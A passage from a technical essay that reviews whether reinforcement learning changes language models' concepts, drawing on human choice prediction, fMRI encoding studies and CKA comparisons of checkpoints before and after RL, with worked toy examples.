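Post-training could cause this just by making models more certain. If the model's probability for 10 cents rises from 0.70 to 0.93, its average score worsens from 0.61 to 0.84, because it now gives a probability of only 0.07 to what the other 30% of people answered. Its accuracy, the share of people who gave the model's top answer, stays at 70% because 10 cents is still its top answer. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options. Accuracy fell too, so post-training must also have changed which answers some models ranked first.

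Training on different data can have the opposite effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices. Fine-tuning improved its predictions of people in experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). RL can also help if it rewards predicting people. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), this kind of RL was about as accurate as SFT. What the training rewards or imitates therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses RL.

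### How both results can hold

A model can produce a good map by always picking the answer that most people would pick. The Psych-201 score penalises such certainty, because it also counts the people who answered differently.

A model can also share people's concepts but make different choices. For example, it may represent bats, balls and prices as people do, yet answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, where most people answer 10. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in psycholinguistics and reasoning. They suggest that base models learn human heuristics and biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them, but they didn't test this explanation.

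Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's decisions in some games but better in others. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and build reputations, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to textbook predictions, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71.

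There is also a mathematical reason to expect some loss. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start from the standard objective for preference training, which raises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point. Its best solution is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β).

If the old probabilities match people exactly, any reward that favours some responses over others makes the match worse. In the bat-and-ball example, a reward of 1 for the correct answer and a β of 0.59 would lower the probability of 10 cents from 0.70 to 0.30. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on human-written responses, weighting some more than others. Unseen human responses became less likely whether the weights favoured responses people liked or ones they disliked.

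The prompts differ too, and each study's prompts suit the kind of model that did better in it. Studdiford and colleagues gave a bare instruction with no worked examples, though they added "Answer:" for base models. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow such requests, whereas a base model may continue with something else. A Psych-201 transcript contains many earlier responses in the same format, so a base model only has to continue the pattern. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompts, the probability that base models gave to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

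A low score on the concept map may therefore mean only that the model answers badly. *Cat, Rat, Meow* tests this directly by scoring the same instruction-tuned models on both their activations and their prompted answers. The task was to choose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, so guessing would be right half the time. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

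| Instruction-tuned model | Agreement from activations | Agreement from answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% | 1% |
| OpenELM 1.1B | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The activations of all four models agree with people about equally well, but only one model's answers agree that well. Judged by its answers alone, OpenELM would seem to have no human-like concepts. The activation figures are somewhat inflated because they come from each model's best layer, but that can't explain such large gaps between activations and answers.

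Instruction tuning also raised the agreement measured from activations in Qwen2.5-7B, from 66% to 79%, but barely changed it in Llama 3.1 8B, from 81% to 82%. So in certain models, some of the improvement on Studdiford's map may come from changes in internal representations, not just from better answering, but the map alone can't show how much.

### The same activations, different answers

The last step in a language model is a readout that turns the final activations into a score for each possible token. Suppose that, on the bat-and-ball problem, two activations matter. One tracks the quick subtraction that gives 10 cents, and the other tracks the algebra that gives 5. Both equal 1. The readout multiplies each by a weight, and the probability of "10 cents" is

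p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂))),

where w₁ is the weight on the quick subtraction and w₂ the weight on the algebra. Training can change the weights and leave the activations alone.

| | Base model | Larger w₁ | Larger w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Weights w₁, w₂ | 1.85, 1.00 | 3.55, 1.00 | 1.85, 2.70 |
| Probability of "10 cents" | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Average −ln p for people's answers | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
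| People who gave the model's top answer | 70% | 70% | 30% |

In the last column, both the score and the accuracy get worse, just as Binz and colleagues found, although nothing before the readout has changed. Different readout weights could equally make a model's answers more human-like. So neither study is direct evidence about internal representations. If RL lowered either score, the model's concepts might still be intact.

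Real networks can show a similar gap between their representations and their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, probes told the two apart well but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers worse. When the models had to judge whether negated statements were true, probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training repaired their answers.

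However, the cause is sometimes earlier in the network than the final readout. For two of the models, Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of training and combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. On the authorship task, changes to the weights in the early layers were responsible. From the middle of the network onward, the change was in the activations for the question after the text, rather than in those for the text itself. Post-training had altered how the model used what it had read. The bat-and-ball example shows what is possible, but we can't tell from a particular model's answers alone whether it works that way.

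### Separating reinforcement learning from the rest

The main comparisons in both studies don't isolate RL, because the post-trained models have usually had SFT too. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI are more useful because the institute publishes checkpoints from several stages. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and finally RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses rewards that a program can check.

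In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested these checkpoints, as Studdiford and colleagues did. They told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They asked 200 times and measured the distance between the requested and actual shares, where 0 is a perfect match. An instruction-tuned model may answer A every time, even though it can correctly describe the 70/30 split.

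| OLMo 2 after | Map R², 7B model | Map R², 13B model | Distance from requested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.179 | 0.299 | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.347 | 0.392 | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.357 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.442 |

SFT made the concept maps more human-like and the choices less faithful to the requested probabilities. A single model family can therefore show both kinds of result. Most of the change in each column came before RL. RL had no consistent effect on the maps, as R² fell by 0.116 in the 7B model and rose by 0.008 in the 13B model. With one checkpoint of each size, it's hard to say whether the 7B model's drop reflects RL in general or something specific to that model.

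Studdiford and colleagues include a third series, based on Llama 3.1 8B, but two of its labels appear to be wrong. In their full ranking, the R² of 0.358 listed for the base model belongs to Tulu 3, the final model in the series. The 0.424 listed for RLVR belongs to Meta's own instruction-tuned model, which was trained differently. With these labels corrected, RL raised R² only from 0.352 to 0.358.

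All three comparisons measure what RL adds after SFT and DPO, which may differ from what it does to a base model. Newer Olmo models allow a cleaner test. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a version with SFT and RL but no DPO, and the European Open Source AI Index lists a 7-billion-parameter "RL-Zero" model for programming alongside its base model. The RL-Zero model, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained without SFT. Binz and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models, but they report average effects by model type, such as instruction-tuned or reasoning, not by training stage. Researchers could run both tests on the RL-Zero model and its base, with a few sample answers in each prompt so the base model can follow the format. They would also need a matching SFT model and activations from the same prompts.

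## Similarity to brain activity: predicting fMRI responses

A model's answers reveal its concepts only through its choice of words. With brain recordings, researchers can instead compare the network's internal activity with a person's brain activity while both process the same text. Most such studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and typically records one number per voxel every two seconds.

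Voxel activity and network activations have no common scale, so researchers fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's activity from the network's activations. If the predictions are also accurate on new text, the network must carry some information related to what the voxel responds to.

### From a story to a score

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The words appeared one at a time for half a second each, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covers about four words. There are 1,211 images per person.

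The language model reads the same chapter, and the researchers average its activations over the words that belong to each image. Blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after the words that caused the change, so they join the averages for the current image and the five before it into one long list. For BERT, an older language model with 768 activations per token, the list has 4,608 numbers. Ridge regression then finds the weights w for one voxel that minimise

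Σ (yₜ − w · xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where yₜ is the voxel's activity in image t, xₜ is the list of activations, and w · xₜ is their weighted sum. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, 4,608 weights could fit the 900 or so training images perfectly, noise included, and then predict new images badly.

Merlin and Toneva fit the weights on three quarters of the chapter, predict brain activity for the remaining quarter, and repeat until they have predicted every quarter. The score for a voxel is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. To estimate the noise ceiling, they measure how well one reader's brain activity predicts another's.

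Many studies then divide the correlation by the ceiling. According to *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this in an influential 2021 comparison of 43 models and called the result a brain score. A correlation of 0.10 with a ceiling of 0.25 becomes a brain score of 0.40. This division doesn't change which of two checkpoints scores higher on the same recordings, because both have the same ceiling.

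### What the regression leaves out

An encoding model tests containment because it fits weights. For each voxel, it can use whatever mixture of activations predicts best and give everything else a weight near zero. If a voxel responds to some of the ten human concepts in the toy network from the first section, the best weights on those concepts are the same before and after RL adds ten new directions. With enough data, the score is also the same, and it would be even if RL had added a thousand. Probes for human concepts have the same weakness, but RSA doesn't.

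With limited data, new directions that are useless for prediction slightly reduce the variance explained, because the regression still has to estimate their weights. Suppose the ten human concepts account for 10% of a voxel's variance. Ordinary regression on 900 images would then explain about 9.0% of the variance in new images using only those ten directions, and about 8.0% with ten useless ones added. The ridge penalty makes the loss smaller. Still, a slight fall after RL could mean that the model had gained something new while keeping every human concept.

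An obvious response is to run the regression backwards and predict the network from the brain, as Muzellec and Kar did with monkey neurons. In the toy network, the brain could predict all ten directions before RL but only half of the twenty directions after it. However, a reverse score can improve for bad reasons. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Jon Gauthier and Roger Levy, who predicted BERT's sentence representations from fMRI after various kinds of fine-tuning. Training on language-understanding tasks made the predictions worse, and only training on scrambled sentences improved them. Presumably the model then kept less information about word order, so there was less to predict from the brain recordings.

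### Rebuilding the score from simple features

In Schrimpf's comparison, GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted brain activity best. On one dataset it explained all of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained networks predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the architecture itself was brain-like.

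Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the same three datasets to find out what the models were capturing. They focused on the Pereira dataset, which has two fMRI experiments. Nine people read 96 short passages in the first and six read 72 in the second, with one scan after each sentence.

Feghhi and colleagues found a problem with earlier studies, which had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets. A test sentence therefore often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so neighbouring scans look alike whatever the sentences say. To test the effect of this, they built features with no linguistic content, which encoded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. With shuffled data, these features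 predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second.

Shuffling also affected which layers looked most brain-like. Across GPT2-XL's layers, scores from shuffled data correlated negatively with scores from held-out passages (−0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments). If a shuffled split can largely reverse the ranking of layers, it could also reverse the ranking of two checkpoints.

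The team therefore put each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set. Two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, then accounted for 98.4% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment, and all of it in the second. For trained GPT2-XL, the team added one kind of feature at a time and measured how much of the model's explained variance the features accounted for.

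| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate lists for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The features in the second row contain no information about context, except through a step that replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for. Leaving out that step made little difference. The structure features in the last row are less simple than they look, because the team obtained them by averaging a language model's own representations of 100 sentences with the same grammar.

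The results were no better on the other two datasets. One was recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain, and a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained in that data. The other was recorded from people listening to stories, and GPT2-XL predicted it no better than chance.

These results make the usual score a poor detector of damage from RL. Training on mathematics would hardly affect how well a model encodes the length of a sentence or the words in it. Even if RL removed everything else that GPT2-XL shares with the brain, the score would fall by only about a fifth in the first experiment and a tenth in the second. Reporting how much each checkpoint explains beyond the simple features would be more informative. Feghhi and colleagues point out that this remainder may be larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person, which they didn't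 analyse.

### A stricter standard

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that good predictions aren't enough to call a model brain-aligned, and proposes four requirements that it should meet together:

- The model's activations predict the brain better than simple features do, and better than deliberately spoiled activations, such as ones shifted in time or computed from shuffled words.
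- The model's pattern of results across brain areas resembles the pattern found when comparing one brain recording with another.
- Removing one kind of information from the activations harms prediction where that information should matter, and not everywhere.
- The model's score comes reasonably close to the score that one brain recording gets when predicting another.

Jia tested language models on three sets of electrical and magnetic recordings, and no model met any of the four requirements. But only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero, whereas published encoding studies nearly always report positive scores. The recordings, or the way Jia processed the activations, may have made prediction unusually hard.

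It's also unclear whether a human brain would pass. When Jia tested brain recordings in place of a model, they met the second requirement in one dataset but not in another. Only a simulated signal, planted for the test, met all four requirements. If the standard is that strict, a base model and its RL-trained version will probably both fail, and we will learn nothing about RL by comparing them.

The third requirement could be useful on its own, though. A researcher could remove information about quantity from both checkpoints and see whether predictions for brain areas involved in calculation get worse by the same amount. If they worsened much less after RL, the model's match to those areas would no longer depend on the same information, even if its total score hadn't changed.

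### Training a model to be unlike the brain

In their main experiment, Merlin and Toneva trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to be worse at predicting brain activity while staying just as good at predicting text. This provides a positive control in the right direction, which the odd-one-out test still lacks.

To do this, Merlin and Toneva attached a second output to the model and trained it to predict the reader's brain activity as accurately as possible. They reversed the sign of the training signal that passed from this output to the rest of the network, so the rest of the network changed in ways that made brain activity harder to predict. At the same time, they trained the model on an ordinary language-modelling objective. For comparison, they put a second copy of each model through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order, so that this copy had no real link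 between text and brain activity to unlearn.

The score detected the change. The misaligned version of BERT predicted brain activity significantly worse than the comparison version for seven of the eight people who read *Harry Potter*, and for all six people in a second dataset, who read stories from a radio programme. The drop was largest in brain areas that process language. The effect was weaker for GPT-2 on the radio stories.

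Overall, the misaligned models also lost some linguistic ability. Merlin and Toneva trained probes on more than 200 datasets to test the models' representations for information such as parts of speech, the roles of nouns in a sentence, and whether a subject agrees with its verb. BERT trained on *Harry Potter* got worse in all five areas tested, which were syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse. In the other BERT and Llama experiments, the significant losses were in syntax and either semantics or morphology. GPT-2's results were weaker, with a loss on *Harry Potter* that just missed significance (p = 0.055) and no consistent pattern on the radio stories.

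Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. I am wary of that conclusion if it means that resembling a brain makes a model good at language.

 

Information about grammar and meaning helps predict brain activity, so training that removes whatever predicts brain activity will also remove some of that information. The models still predicted text as well as before, so checking the quality of a model's writing could miss this kind of loss.

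The experiment is only a partial control for RL. It shows that an encoding model can detect the removal of structure that brains and networks share, at least when training targets that structure directly. It doesn't show how the model's score changes when training adds non-human structure, and the toy network suggests that the score would change very little. Merlin and Toneva also scored only the last layer, so some of the missing information may have survived in earlier layers.

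### Instruction tuning and specialised models

Evidence on ordinary post-training is mixed. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that instruction tuning raised brain alignment by an average of 6.2% across three sets of recordings. When the researchers tuned LLaMA-7B and tested it at intervals, its alignment rose steadily. A version trained on the same data without the instructions also improved, but by less, so some of the gain came from more training text.

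Feghhi and colleagues list a version of this work among both the studies that shuffled the Pereira sentences and those that used the story recordings on which GPT2-XL performed at chance. The 6.2% may therefore partly reflect something other than language. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models and also found that instruction tuning helped. But *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues found no advantage for two instruction-tuned LLaMA models when people read naturally.

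Sourati's team suspected that averaging over the whole brain hides the effects of training. They made six versions of each of three language models, specialised for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social or abstract content, either by fine-tuning or with a prompt. For each kind of content, they ranked the six versions by how well they predicted activity in the associated brain region, relative to the rest of the brain. The matching version would have an average rank of 3.5 by chance, but for prompted LLaMA on one dataset its average rank was 1.94. The matching versions beat chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, 12 of them significantly. Specialising the models hardly changed how well they predicted activity across the whole brain.

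RL on mathematics might do something similar, improving predictions in regions for number and reasoning while making them worse elsewhere. If the gains and losses cancelled out, the shift would be visible in the results for each region but not in an average across them. Such a shift would suggest that the model had specialised, which is no reason to call it less human.

### Game-playing agents and human players

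Neuroscientists began comparing RL agents with people, mostly using video games, before they began comparing RL-trained language models with people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders. The researchers ran the same screens through a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the game's score how much reward to expect from each possible action.

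The DQN's hidden layers predicted activity in areas running from visual cortex to the parietal and motor areas that guide movement. In all but one participant, they predicted this activity better than the raw pixels, a DQN trained on a different game, and a network trained without reward to compress and reconstruct the screen. Learning from reward therefore produced features that matched players' brain activity better than learning to reconstruct the screen did.

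Some of those features were also easy to describe. In Pong, the distances between game states in the DQN's last two hidden layers correlated at 0.53 and 0.55 with distances based on the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's speed. So outcome-based RL doesn't always lead to alien concepts, but Pong has few things worth representing, and any player needs to know where the ball is.

Cross and colleagues also scored each of the 64 feature detectors in one layer separately. In Enduro, a detector for cars and the edges of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in every player, while a detector for the game's score display was among the worst in five of the six. An encoding model that uses the whole layer can give the second detector little weight and still score highly. Scoring the detectors separately shows that part of the network has no good match in the brain, so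 repeating this analysis before and after RL might reveal new structure that the total score would miss.

Later work with other games has been less favorable to RL agents. *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization* (2025) compared an agent trained on Super Mario Bros. with an untrained network of the same architecture, on both familiar and unfamiliar levels. Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, describe the brain predictions of networks trained this way as brittle.

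In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared how well RL agents and language models predicted fMRI recordings of people working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The language models had been trained to reason, typically with RL on mathematics and code, and read a description of each screen. In visual areas, the best of them reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best RL agent stayed below 0.015. An untrained language model did about as well as the RL agents.

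Language models that have been through heavy RL still predict fMRI responses far better than an untrained network does, but pretraining could account for the whole advantage. Botos and colleagues didn't test the base models, so their comparison would not show whether RL had lowered the score, even by half.

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the same games using models that see the screen. Without a text prompt, a general vision-language model had an average correlation of 0.029 across the brain, and a model fine-tuned to operate software and play games had 0.027. An RL agent had 0.005, but this isn't a fair test of its representations because the team used its record of actions rather than its hidden layers.

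The comparison between the two larger models is more informative. Oota and colleagues prompted each model either to choose an action or to reason about the scene, and the two models predicted brain activity about equally well overall. The team then calculated each prompt's unique contribution. In the general model, the action prompt contributed 12.4% of the explained variance and the reasoning prompt 9.5%. In the action model, the figures were 25.6% and −8.2%, where the negative value means that adding the reasoning features made predictions on new data slightly worse. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of this difference between the models, since the action model also came from an earlier generation of Qwen.

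### Reward and language

A search found no fMRI comparisons of the same language model before and after RL. In the closest experiment, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models from scratch. They also scanned 102 adults on their first day of learning Brocanto2, an artificial language for describing moves in a board game. The learners judged whether sentences were grammatical and were told after each one whether they were right.

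The team trained three transformers with the same two-layer design. One learned to predict the next word. The other two learned to judge grammar, one from labelled examples and the other by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The team compared the models with the learners' brain activity using RSA, and controlled for sentence length and for the similarities found in an untrained model.

The word-prediction model's representations matched activity across much of the brain, even though the people were doing the grammar task. The RL model reached an average peak accuracy of 96% over ten training runs, but its representations did not significantly match activity anywhere. This is the clearest evidence here that a network can learn a language task from reward without representing the language as people do.

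These results don't show that reward caused the RL model's unreliable match to the brain, because the model trained on labelled examples had an unreliable match too. Its brain maps from different training runs had an average correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13, compared with about 0.86 for the word-prediction model. The difference may come more from the task than from reward, since judging grammar requires only a yes or a no, whereas predicting words requires keeping track of what could come next. The RL model also had no pretraining to preserve, unlike a language model that has already learned from human text. Because RSA fits no weights, an encoding model might still have found information in the RL network that predicts brain activity.

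Researchers could run the missing comparison on existing recordings, using the Olmo 3 RL-Zero model and its base. They would need to hold out whole stories, subtract what simple features explain, and report every layer and region. They would also need to decide in advance how to extract the activations, because the method can change the result. When Oota and colleagues tested a reasoning model, its written reasoning scored lower than its final answer if they used the last token (0.012 versus 0.031), but higher if they averaged over all the tokens (0.036).

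The harder problem is that the text may never activate what RL added, just as pictures of everyday objects may not in the odd-one-out test. Nearly all the language recordings come from people reading or listening to stories and short passages. To test what RL added, researchers would have to scan people solving the kind of problems the model trained on, and give the model the same problems.

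## Similarity between networks: comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can measure how reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's representations by running the same passages through checkpoints saved before and after RL and comparing the geometry of their activations. Unlike a comparison with people, this doesn't require human data for every set of inputs, so researchers can easily do it with any text. Two recent studies did this with language models, and both found that RL changed the geometry far less than other kinds of training did.

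### Centered kernel alignment

The usual score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher makes a table X for the first network, with one row per input and one column per activation, and subtracts each column's average from its entries. Table Y holds the second network's activations for the same inputs. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how closely one activation in the first network varies with one activation in the second. The denominator measures the same thing within each network, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

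Suppose the first network's two activations are the signals a and b, and the second's are a and c. The signals are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Over n inputs, YᵀX has one entry equal to n, because both networks contain a, and three entries equal to 0. The numerator is therefore n². XᵀX has two entries equal to n and two equal to 0, so its size is n√2, and so is that of YᵀY. CKA is therefore n²/(2n²) = 0.5, a reasonable value for two networks that share half their content.

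CKA can also be described as the cosine between the two networks' tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) does in its survey of these measures. This makes it a close relative of RSA, which correlates such tables. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) notes that shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging all the activations leaves the score unchanged. Stretching them along a single direction does change it.

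The toy network from the first section had the human geometry before RL, so CKA between its checkpoints before and after RL equals the correlation with the human table given there. CKA measures geometry, and it falls when strong enough new structure appears.

CKA can also be high when the representations are unrelated. For two tables of unrelated random noise, it is about d/(d + n), where d is the number of activations and n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and 4,096 activations, a common number in models of 8 billion parameters, CKA is about 0.98. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions than noise, so the score for unrelated networks is usually much lower, but researchers need to check. The simplest check is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that the calculation pairs each input with the wrong one. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models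 that control robots, two layers of one model had a CKA of 0.79, and shuffling reduced it to 0.02.

### Two measurements of reinforcement learning

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained several open models in two stages. The first, which they call mid-training, continued ordinary training on about 27 billion tokens of text, much of it worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. The second was RL with automatically checked answers. For three models with about 8 billion parameters each, they fed the same texts to the base, mid-trained and RL-trained versions: 200 passages from Wikipedia, 200 from a collection of web pages and 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each text and computed CKA at every layer.

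For each training stage, the table gives the lowest CKA across layers and the pass rate on 200 problems from MATH500, a set of harder math questions that the team kept out of the RL training.

| | Granite-3.3 | LLaMA-3.1 | Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest CKA, before and after mid-training | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Lowest CKA, before and after RL | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| Pass rate, base model | 16.9% | 2.6% | 66.6% |
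| Pass rate after mid-training | 75.5% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Pass rate after RL | 79.5% | 64.6% | 83.0% |

RL raised the pass rate by more than 21 points in both LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H but hardly changed the geometry of their representations. The high CKA scores aren't an artefact of having few texts, because mid-training brought the score as low as 0.41 with the same number of texts and the same method. CKA also shouldn't be read as a measure of how much a model has learned, because mid-training changed Nemotron-H's geometry more than any other model's, yet its pass rate fell by 5 points.

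Mid-training changed the weights far more than RL did, though, so the comparison isn't fair. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed the weights by about 17.5% of their size, compared with 0.03% for RL. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether RL preserves geometry because it uses a reward or because it changes the weights so little. The RL also started from mid-trained models that could already write long solutions. When Runwal and colleagues applied RL to base models, it changed the weights by about as little but improved performance much less.

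Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a matched comparison of RL and SFT in *RL's Razor*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with RL and others with SFT on the same prompts. They then picked an RL model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared each with the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training.

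They used a variant of CKA called CKNNA, which only includes pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. Ordinary CKA uses all pairs, so broad differences, such as between paragraphs on football and chemistry, can account for most of the score. CKNNA depends on finer distinctions, such as those among paragraphs on football. Like ordinary CKA, the odd-one-out test had trouble with this kind of detail. On CKNNA, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

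Both models had learned the task equally well, but on text unrelated to the task, the RL model's finer geometry stayed much closer to where it began (0.94, compared with 0.56 for the other model). The 0.94 isn't comparable with the 0.999 in *PRISM*, because the two scores weight the pairs differently and the models and training also differed.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to the source of the training examples. They illustrate this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. In one version of SFT, the network is trained to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, so it has to change even where it already gave other correct answers. RL rewards any correct answer, so it mostly reinforces the ones the network already gives. A language model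 can likewise solve a problem in many ways. RL reinforces solutions the model generated itself, while SFT trains it to reproduce solutions from another source.

The SFT solutions in these experiments came from other AI models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so part of the drift may come from imitating a different model's style. When the team instead ran SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model, the resulting model forgot no more of its earlier skills than the RL-trained one. This suggests that SFT is not inherently disruptive.

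### How ability can rise while the score stays high

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so small changes in its choices add up. Suppose a problem has ten points at which a wrong choice ruins the solution. A model that gets each of them right 92% of the time will solve the whole problem about 43% of the time. Raising 92% to 96% brings the success rate to about 66%, an increase slightly larger than LLaMA-3.1's gain from RL. A modest shift in the activations at ten tokens out of a thousand could be enough to produce this improvement, and it would barely change the geometry. This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which changing about 4% of a base model's tokens produced most of the gain from RL.

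If that were the whole explanation, a high CKA would be good evidence that RL leaves a model's concepts alone. But CKA can also stay high when training replaces something completely. Take the two networks from before and make the shared signal ten times larger, so that the first network has the activations 10a and b, and the second has 10a and c. The signal 10a has a variance of 100. The numerator becomes (100n)², or 10,000n², and each factor in the denominator becomes n√(100² + 1²). CKA is therefore

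10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

The second network lacks b and the first lacks c. With equal scales, this difference halved the score, but now it lowers the score by only one ten-thousandth. The drop is smaller because CKA uses squared variances, so a direction's influence grows with the fourth power of its size.

| Size of a relative to b and c | Share of each network's variance that the other lacks | CKA |
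|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.988 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 0.9992 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9999 |

The lowest score for RL in *PRISM*, 0.9993, is close to the score in the fourth row. CKA can miss an even larger change if it is spread across many small directions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,200 and 1,000 others have a variance of 1 each. Training that replaced all 1,000 would change 45% of the network's variance and still leave CKA at 0.9993. RL surely didn't change these three models that much, given how little it changed their weights, but the CKA score alone doesn't rule it out.

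If RL adds ten alien directions to the toy network, each one fifth as strong as the ten human ones, people can't describe half of the network's directions afterwards, but CKA between the checkpoints is still 0.9992. *PRISM* found almost exactly the same score for Nemotron-H.

The size of a direction in the activations is a poor guide to how much the network uses it, because each layer multiplies the activations it receives by weights. For example, a weight of 1 on b and 0.1 on 10a gives the two signals equal influence on the next computation. A new direction could therefore be small in the activations and still determine the model's answer.

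*PRISM* averaged the activations over each text's tokens, which makes such changes even harder to detect because it dilutes anything that happens at only a few tokens. If RL creates a feature with a value of 5 at one token of a 100-token problem and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.05. If training moved a feature from one token to another, the average would not change.

The texts, like the pictures in the odd-one-out test and the stories in the fMRI studies, may also never have activated what RL added. They were encyclopedia entries, web pages and GSM8K questions. None was the RL model's own reasoning, which had a median length of between 1,188 and 1,780 tokens on MATH500. A more demanding test would run both checkpoints over solutions that the RL model wrote and compare the activations token by token. As far as I can tell, this would take little more work than the original test.

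### The size of a change and its importance

CKA measures how much a layer has changed. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that change most are also the ones that matter most. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage or translate.

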